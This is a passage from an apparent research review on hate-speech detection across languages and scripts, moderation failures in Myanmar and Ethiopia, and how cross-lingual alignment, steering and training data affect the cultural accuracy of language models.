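Many people switch languages within a sentence or write one language in another's script. The Hindi test cases in Multilingual HateCheck are in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi is online, but the word list that Sabadin and colleagues tested has its Hindi entries in Devanagari. The list matched none of the cases, so it flagged no harmless ones and missed all the hateful ones. If a report included only false positives, the list would appear to treat romanised Hindi the most fairly of all the languages.

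Models that learn from data can have a milder form of the same problem. A word in an unfamiliar script breaks into different tokens, and informal spelling varies between writers, so the model may not connect the word with what it learned from the usual spelling. The model that Röttger and colleagues tested caught 61% of hateful Arabic cases spelled in Latin letters and numerals, but 86% of those using accepted alternative spellings in Arabic script. In Mandarin, it caught 77% of hateful cases written in pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese, but 89% of those that replaced a character with one that sounds the same.

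Toxicity is also harder to detect when a post mixes languages, because the detector has to work out which language each word belongs to before judging it. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) added six types of multilingual case to a Hindi test, and every model tested did very poorly on them. Such tests are still rare. Ng and colleagues left mixed-language cases for future work, although they describe mixing as a common way to evade moderation in Southeast Asia. Tests in a single language may therefore make detectors look better than they are on real posts.

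### Myanmar and Ethiopia

The best-known failure of moderation outside English was in Myanmar, where people used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, before and during the military's atrocities against them in 2017. Facebook acknowledged in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) that it hadn't done enough before 2018 to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence.

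That statement responded to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) by BSR, a consultancy. Facebook had commissioned and paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR interviewed about 60 people affected by Facebook's role in Myanmar or working on the problem. They generally thought Facebook's written rules were adequate but poorly enforced. Local organisations had been raising concerns since 2012, and some felt that Facebook had left finding hate speech to them.

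The main failures were in staffing and enforcement. BSR called for more Burmese staff who understood the country's politics and conflicts. At the time of its assessment, Facebook had just over 60 people working on Myanmar, which had about 20 million users, and planned to have 100 by the end of 2018. Interviewees doubted that AI could handle written Burmese, for which there was little training data, but BSR didn't test a classifier, so its report can't show how much hate speech a better one would have caught.

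Facebook (2018) reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018. The figure suggests enforcement had increased but doesn't measure how much hate speech remained.

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) covers 232 Facebook posts that the group identified between August 2025 and July 2026 and considered serious enough to restrict under international human rights law. More than half disappeared before the group reported them, but over a third of the original posts were still online after a month, and reports and appeals had little effect. The sample isn't representative, and the group couldn't tell whether a post had been deleted by software, moderators or the user who wrote it.

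Most of the posts dehumanised people, treated a whole group as criminals or spread false stories about them, without explicitly calling for violence. This kind of hate is harder to detect automatically than open threats. Policy may also matter. Human Rights Myanmar notes that proactive moderation fell sharply, according to Facebook's own data, after the company announced a policy of "more speech, fewer mistakes".

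According to a 2023 Amnesty International report cited by Sabadin and colleagues, Meta's moderation systems failed to respond properly to Facebook posts attacking Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms amplified such posts. Moderation systems include rules and staff as well as software, so this finding doesn't show that the classifiers failed. GPT-4o's weak results in Tigrinya show that detection in the region's languages is difficult, but not what went wrong at Meta.

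Wrongful removal is harder to study, because outsiders can't easily examine a post once it is gone. Muhammad and colleagues report that platforms in the Global South have censored posts by searching for keywords without considering the context. The Arabic tests suggest a similar risk, since two systems flagged most of the harmless cases of some types. But neither study examined posts that a platform had removed, so they can't show how often platforms remove harmless posts by Arabic speakers.

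### One cause or several?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and under-protection both happen because detectors judge a message by its wording instead of by what it does. Such a detector will flag someone who quotes an insult to condemn it, and miss an insult made entirely of ordinary words. It can't distinguish a stranger who tells a child "don't tell your mum about our chats" from an older brother who says the same thing, perhaps to keep a present a surprise.

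The errors in well-resourced languages support this explanation. PolyGuard flagged 61% of the harmless English cases, though it can't have lacked English training data. Negated hate and counter-speech were also hard to classify in every language in Multilingual HateCheck.

The researchers also point out that detectors too often flag African American English (AAE) as toxic, even though English has more training data than any other language. But AAE itself is scarce in training data, so a shortage of data could explain this example just as well.

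A shortage of suitable data explains why some languages do worse than others better than judging by wording does. Judging by wording alone would not easily explain why PolyGuard's AUC is 0.87 in English and 0.59 in Arabic. Pangea improved in Tagalog once it had Tagalog examples, and local labels helped a small model beat GPT-4o in most of the African languages. Language models' own safety behaviour also tends to be weaker in languages with fewer resources. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) found this for toxic output, and a review by Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) warns of it more generally.

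The two explanations are compatible, because scarce training data can lead a model to judge posts by their wording. A model that understands little of a language may have to rely on the few words it recognises. But adding more posts may not fix this if nearly all the hateful examples are explicit, as the persistent errors on counter-speech in Southeast Asian languages suggest. If the only problem is that a detector's scores are too high or too low in one language, changing the threshold for that language corrects it.

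Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether a detector that judges behaviour would treat languages more evenly. It would still need to understand each language and often the conversation around a message. To separate the effects of scarce training data from those of judging by wording, researchers could train two copies of one model on equal numbers of Tagalog posts. One copy would get ordinary labelled posts, and the other pairs with similar wording, one harmful and one harmless. If both copies improved equally, scarce data would be the better explanation. If the pairs reduced both kinds of error much more, that would support the claim that judging by wording contributes to both.

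## Does better transfer between languages help or harm cultural accuracy?

Better transfer helps when the right answer is the same everywhere, but it can do harm when the answer depends on culture. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) gives an example of each. The percentage of the human body that is water doesn't depend on language, but the right emergency number depends on the country. A model that learned both answers from American text and carried them over to Greek would get the percentage right but tell Greek users to call 911.

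### The most that copying can achieve

We can write the right answer to a question as *f*(*m*, *c*), where *m* is the meaning of the question and *c* is the culture of the person asking. Suppose a model has learned every answer that people in culture A would give, and gives the same answers to questions with the same meaning in culture B's language. Its answer is always *f*(*m*, A), so its accuracy in culture B is

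the share of questions for which *f*(*m*, A) = *f*(*m*, B)

If cultures A and B agree on 70 of 100 scenarios, a model that always gives A's answer gets 100 right for A and 70 right for B. It may still interpret the text of the other 30 perfectly. For example, it correctly identifies that relatives are greeting each other with kisses, but answers "happiness" where most people in B would be embarrassed.

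Greater fluency in B's language can't raise the score above 70. If the model understood only 80 of the scenarios and got the rest wrong, it would score about 0.8 × 70 = 56, and better language skills could add up to 14 points. Once it understands all 100, further fluency only makes it give the same 30 wrong answers more reliably.

Choosing a different set of answers doesn't help much either. A model that gives both cultures the same answers can be right for both on the 70 scenarios where they agree, but for at most one of them on each of the other 30. Its average accuracy is therefore at most (70 + 70 + 30) / 200 = 85%. Different answers can change how the errors are split between A and B, but the total can't fall below 30.

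Agreement can be much lower than 70%. On CuLEmo's deliberately divisive situations, a model that perfectly reproduced the German answers would score only 29% against the Indian answers.

This limit applies only to a model that ignores culture. A model can do better if it has a clue to *c*, such as the language of the question, though that clue is unreliable. Cross-lingual alignment could weaken it by making the representations of a sentence and its translation more alike.

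### The transfer–localisation plane

To find out whether this happens, Han and colleagues plotted alignment methods on a graph they call the transfer–localisation plane. The vertical axis, transfer, is the change in accuracy on Global MMLU, a set of academic questions translated into many languages. The horizontal axis, localisation, is the change in accuracy on BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries. A good method would move a model up and to the right. The researchers call it cultural erasure when a method moves a model up and to the left, improving its general knowledge but making its answers fit local life less well.

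The test used BLEnD questions with the country names removed, so the language was the only clue to the country. The model was Gemma 3 12B, and the languages were Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. The table shows average accuracy before alignment and with each of four alignment methods.

| Method | How it works | Global MMLU | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.9% | 47.6% |
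| English steering | Shifts the model's internal representation of a question towards English, without training | 59.1% | 47.0% |
| MIST | Trains on 6,000 English requests with answers, and on machine translations of them | 59.7% | 46.9% |
| CLO | Uses the same data to train the model to prefer answers in the language of the question | 60.8% | 44.3% |
| MidAlign | Trains on the same data, and also makes translations more alike in a middle layer | 61.2% | 45.0% |

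MidAlign is the most direct form of alignment. If *s* is the model's representation of a sentence, *t* is that of its translation, and *b* stands for each candidate sentence in the training batch in turn, it minimises

−ln( *e*^cos(*s*, *t*) / Σ *e*^cos(*s*, *b*) )

This value falls as the translation becomes more similar to the sentence relative to the other candidates. Training to lower this value made the model's answers less local, even though, unlike the teacher–student method of Reimers and Gurevych, it lets the English representation change.

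All four methods raised the average score for general knowledge and lowered the average for local knowledge. The three that involved training lowered the BLEnD score in every language, but by very different amounts. With CLO, the score fell 7.2 points in Arabic and 0.7 in Chinese. With MidAlign, it fell 6.1 points in Greek but only 0.2 in Spanish, where the general knowledge score rose 1.9 points.

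The models' errors also shifted towards English-speaking countries. About 40% of the BLEnD questions included an answer associated with the United States or Britain, and the models chose those answers more often as their alignment training continued.

The larger losses are harder to interpret because the researchers used a peak learning rate ten times higher for CLO and MidAlign than for MIST, so each training step could change the model much more. Some of the lost local knowledge may be due to ordinary forgetting rather than alignment. English steering avoids this problem because it involves no training, but the loss it caused was only 0.6 points.

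The test also ties each language to one country. Arabic answers have to fit Algeria, so a model that gives the usual Egyptian answer would lose a point.

### Surgical Steering

Han and colleagues next tested whether the models had lost the local knowledge or had just stopped using it. They gave each model 100 BLEnD questions with the country named and the same questions without it, and calculated the average difference between its internal representations of the two versions. This difference, *v*, is a list of numbers that roughly represents the effect of naming the country. They then added it to the model's representation, *h*, of new questions that didn't name a country:

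new *h* = *h* + 2*v*

Gemma 3 12B processes a question through 48 layers in sequence, and the effect of steering depended on the layer. In the MIST model, adding *v* raised the BLEnD score by only 1.2 points at layer 20 but by 7.6 points at layer 28. English steering worked best at around layer 20.

The angle between the English vector and the localising vector may explain this. In the earlier layers, the two lie close to the same line, so a change along one is also a change along the other. At layer 28 they are nearly perpendicular, so the model can be shifted towards the local culture with little shift towards or away from English.

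Surgical Steering combines the English vector at layer 20 with the localising vector at layer 28. Each cell gives accuracy on Global MMLU, then on BLEnD.

| Model | No steering | Localising vector only | Surgical Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 58.9%, 47.6% | 59.2%, 55.3% | 59.4%, 55.4% |
| MIST | 59.7%, 46.9% | 59.8%, 54.5% | 60.1%, 54.4% |
| CLO | 60.8%, 44.3% | 60.8%, 51.9% | 61.0%, 50.9% |

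Nearly all of the improvement comes from the localising vector. Adding the English vector raised general knowledge scores by about 0.2 points and lowered the CLO model's local knowledge score by a point.

With Surgical Steering, the CLO model scored 50.9% on local knowledge, compared with 47.6% for the original model without steering and 55.4% for the original model with it. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment permanently destroys some cultural knowledge. The evidence does not establish this, because they chose which layers to steer by experimenting on the MIST model, and other settings might recover more from CLO. The localising vector also came from BLEnD questions, so part of its benefit may be specific to that test.

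Steering avoids the formal limit by supplying the missing *c*, but someone must first decide which culture the answer should fit.

### English-like processing inside the model

Wendler and colleagues (2024), cited by Han and colleagues, found that models convert questions in other languages into a shared internal form that is closer to English, then convert the answer back. This could explain why models often give American answers in other languages. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it said orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly said green.

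A model can pass through an English-like middle stage and still give an answer that isn't American. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) looked at the answers three models would have given if they had stopped at an intermediate layer. As the models' representations settled, the answers moved towards the stereotypical culture of the prompt's language. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that local knowledge is easier to influence in the deeper layers.

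Ye, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Cross-lingual Latent Transplantation*, more directly tested the effect of mixing languages inside a model. They gave a model a question in one language, copied the activity of one layer, and pasted it into a layer of the same model while it processed the question in another language. They tried every pair of layers, or 1,024 combinations for a 32-layer model.

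Pasting English activity into other languages often improved accuracy on a reasoning test. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 40.3%, averaged over all pairs of layers, when the researchers pasted the attention part of a layer. For questions about public opinion in different countries, they instead pasted activity from the local language into English. This lowered the average accuracy of all three main models, although accuracy improved for some pairs of layers.

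Knowledge from two languages can therefore be complementary, but only if it enters the model at the right place. The researchers also conclude that cultural knowledge depends more on the feed-forward part of each layer than on attention. This conclusion is weakly supported, because the averages for Mistral were 66.5% and 66.4%, and only Llama 2 showed a clear difference. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

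### What smaller languages gain

Without transfer, models often hardly work in languages with little training data. Even in Han and colleagues' test, where all the languages had a fair amount of data, MidAlign raised general knowledge scores by 2.9 points in Arabic, the weakest language, compared with 1.9 points in Spanish, the strongest.

The effects of training models on people's preferences between answers also carry over between languages. *Pak3H* (2026), a test of cultural mismatch in Urdu, describes two experiments from 2024 that used only English preferences. One improved the model Aya-23 8B across 23 languages. The other reduced toxic output in 17 languages, with the rate in one small model falling from 46.8% to 3.9%. Collecting separate preferences in each language would have cost far more. However, *Pak3H* points out that these experiments measured overall performance, not whether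 the answers suited each culture.

Transfer can even spread cultural knowledge. If someone asks in Swahili what Greeks traditionally eat at Easter, the right answer is the same as in Greek or English. Because the question names the culture, *c* is fixed, and the answer can transfer between languages like any other fact. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) proposes a training method based on this idea, which uses a model's answers in its stronger languages to improve its cultural knowledge in weaker ones. The formal limit matters when the question doesn't specify a culture and the model has to supply one.

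### Knowledge that a prompt can draw out

Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much cultural knowledge models have but don't use. Each question had two possible answers, one American and one local, such as "George" and "Sergey" for a common name. They compared accuracy on English prompts that included a sentence such as "I live in Russia" with accuracy on prompts in Russian, Turkish, French or Bengali that didn't name the country.

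Models did much better when the country was named, but the gap was smaller in larger models. It fell from 35 percentage points in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to 22 in the 27-billion version, and from 37 points in the 8-billion version of Llama 3.1 to 20 in the 70-billion version. The highly multilingual Aya 8B had the largest gap, at 68 points in Bengali.

The two prompts differ in language as well as in whether they name the country, so weak language skills could have caused part of the gap. But adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, shrank the gap greatly. The models therefore had much of the knowledge already, and a small cue was enough to bring it out.

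Some of the failures were also reasonable. When questions didn't specify a country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of those about cities and 32% of those about names. If someone asks which name is common "here" without saying where they are, declining may be the best response.

When models wrote the same short story 30 times, the versions were more alike if the prompt named the country. Their average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 in the smaller Gemma 2, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o. A language model acting as judge also rated the stories as more stereotypical. Veselovsky and colleagues report that steering, the technique that Han and colleagues later borrowed, kept the variety and reduced the stereotypes.

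This is good evidence that models have learned more local facts than appear in their answers. It is less clear that the same applies to feelings, since naming the country hardly improved accuracy in CuLEmo.

### When the language should make no difference

Han and colleagues count it as a success when a model changes its answer to fit the language, but Resck and colleagues consider this a failure if the user has already said where they are from. In their example, a British user asks about literature, and the model answers with Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish.

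They tested three models with 391 multiple-choice items in eight languages and measured how often the answers matched across languages. Their measure, a version of Fleiss's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two languages gave the same answer 70% of the time and chance alone would produce 25%, κ would be (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. When the prompt didn't state a nationality, κ was 0.31 for Qwen2.5 3B, 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.58 for Gemma 2 27B. Stating one raised κ by only 0.02 to 0.04 on average, although it should have made clear which culture the answer had to fit. Answers were less consistent among languages with less training data.

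The researchers then asked each model every question in all eight languages without naming a country, took its most common answer, and trained it to give that answer in every language. This raised κ by 0.07 to 0.10.

However, as Resck and colleagues acknowledge, a model that gave Mexican users the American answer in every language would be perfectly consistent but inaccurate. They separately measured whether the models still followed the stated nationality, and the models largely did. But a model trained to give the same answer in every language can no longer use the language as a clue to where users are from, and most users don't say.

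### Do better language skills bring a model closer to local values?

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared nine models' responses with surveys of people's values, using prompts in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down the responses. Another model labelled each response as for, against or unclear. The topic's score was the share in favour, excluding unclear responses, so seven in favour, one against and two unclear gave 7 / 8, or 0.875. The researchers then correlated the models' scores with the share of real people in favour of each topic in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

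One study tested whether models that did better on language tests also matched local values better. In Google's Gemma 2 family, they did in all four languages tested (Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese). In the OLMo 2 family, the relationship was positive for Danish and Dutch but not significant for English or Portuguese. Among OpenAI's models, it was not significant for Danish or Dutch and was negative for English and Portuguese. These trends are uncertain because there were only three models per family on average, but they don't support the idea that cultural fit improves automatically with language ability.

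The bias towards American values varied by language. In English and Portuguese, all nine models were closer to American values than to those of the other countries where people speak the language. Only one model was closer to American values in Danish, and none were in Dutch. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that a language spoken mainly in one country gives a model a more uniform picture of that country's culture.

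The test is easier than it sounds because the countries' survey results are similar. Most correlations between them were between 0.7 and 0.95, while the models' highest scores were about 0.7. A program that repeated the American results in every language would probably have matched many of the other countries at least as well as the best model did. The same formal limit applies here, with correlation in place of the share of matching answers.

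### How reliable are these measures?

A model that answers the same question differently each time will match a survey poorly even if its answers are right on average. Rystrøm and colleagues found that the models were less self-consistent than repeated samples of real people. More consistent models also scored higher on cultural fit.

If the survey itself is free of noise, the correlation we can expect to measure is

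true correlation × √(consistency of the model's answers)

A model can seem to move closer to a country's opinions when its answers have only become more consistent. Suppose a model's underlying opinions have a correlation of 0.9 with those of Danes. If its consistency is 0.5, the measured correlation will be about 0.64. If a newer version has the same opinions but a consistency of 0.8, the measured correlation will rise to about 0.80. Rystrøm and colleagues included consistency in their statistical analysis for this reason.

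They also cite Khan and colleagues (2025), who raised concerns that survey-based tests of models are unstable. Bagheri Nezhad describes research by Kabir and colleagues (2025) in which open-ended questions led to different conclusions from multiple-choice ones, because models could express uncertainty or give a plausible answer that wasn't among the choices. A single survey score is therefore weak evidence that a model does or doesn't reflect a culture.

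### How much training data is about culture?

A prompt can draw out only what a model has learned. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 5.6 million pieces of data for cultural content, such as a festival, a local custom or a political preference. The table shows a typical dataset from each stage of training.

| Stage | Dataset | Share with cultural content |
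|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Learning to follow instructions | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% |
| Learning from preferences | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Learning to reason | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline, but the share is higher in the preference data than in the instruction data. The overall fall is partly due to maths problems, which rarely involve culture and make up 42% of the labelled instruction data and 89% of the reasoning data. But the share also falls within a single subject area, the humanities and arts, from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in the instruction data and 36% in the preference data.

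The comparison probably exaggerates the fall. The researchers labelled whole documents from CulturaX but only the user's prompts from the later stages, and a long document has more chances to mention something cultural than a short prompt does. They also took 10,000 documents from each language other than English, so small languages count for more than they would in real training. People also often disagreed about what counts as cultural, with agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranging from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean.

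Adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places it covered but soon stopped raising the share of cultural content, which depended more on who wrote the data. In the Aya Dataset, which volunteers around the world wrote in their own languages, 68% of the prompts had cultural content.

The labels also cast some doubt on Rystrøm and colleagues' explanation for American bias. Brazil accounts for 74% of the cultural texts with an identifiable place in the Portuguese part of CulturaX, compared with 63% for Germany in the German part. Portuguese training data may therefore be less mixed than their explanation requires.

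Sahu and colleagues translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages and trained a small model further on the 15% with cultural content. The model's accuracy rose by 0.2 points on a test of social norms but fell by 0.8 on BLEnD and by 5.0 on maths. In another experiment, they kept all the data and added labels for things like topic, place and type of culture. Compared with training on the same data without labels, accuracy rose by 8.0 points on social norms and fell by 1.0 on BLEnD.

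The labels may have helped the model find and apply what it had learned about norms, but it didn't learn more about everyday life from either method. This isn't surprising, since translating an English prompt into Amharic adds no information about Ethiopia.

### Questions written in each language

Translated tests have the same weakness as translated training data. For *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of 11 languages instead used local sources to write 1,064 questions, each with one short factual answer. Of the 21 models tested in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 68.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6.

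The ranking differed from the one on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge in English. Among the models tested on both, Qwen3.5-Plus fell from second to eighth, while GPT-5.2 rose from seventh to third. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that speaking a language doesn't imply understanding its culture. But SimpleQA doesn't measure how well a model handles other languages, so the change shows only that knowing facts in English doesn't reliably predict knowing local facts elsewhere.

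Claude Opus 4.7's low scores in some languages may reflect caution as well as missing knowledge. It scored 68.9 in French but 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai. It declined to answer 39% of all the questions, far more than any other model, and was right on 64.5% of those it did answer, the second-best figure in the test. Most other models were overconfident. When they reported more than 90% confidence, they were typically right only 20% to 50% of the time, so users had little warning of a wrong answer.

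The exact ranking may also be unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers, including its own. The researchers also used GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao to judge how hard the questions were, and could revise or replace questions that these models answered too easily. This may have lowered the scores of newer models from the same developers.

Chen and colleagues checked whether language itself was the obstacle. In one comparison, models scored 21.1 when the questions were in their original languages and 25.5 when they were in English. Letting the models search the web raised the original-language score to 25.9 and barely changed the English score. Weak language skills therefore explain some of the errors, but most remained after translation. The researchers found direct evidence in English for the answers to only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, which leaves little for a model to transfer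 from English.

Training on local text may improve cultural accuracy more than better transfer between languages does. On the 84 French questions, CroissantLLM, a small model with a French focus, got 11 right, while a general multilingual model of the same size got three. But the two models also differ in other ways, and Mistral 7B, which is larger and less specialised, got 19.
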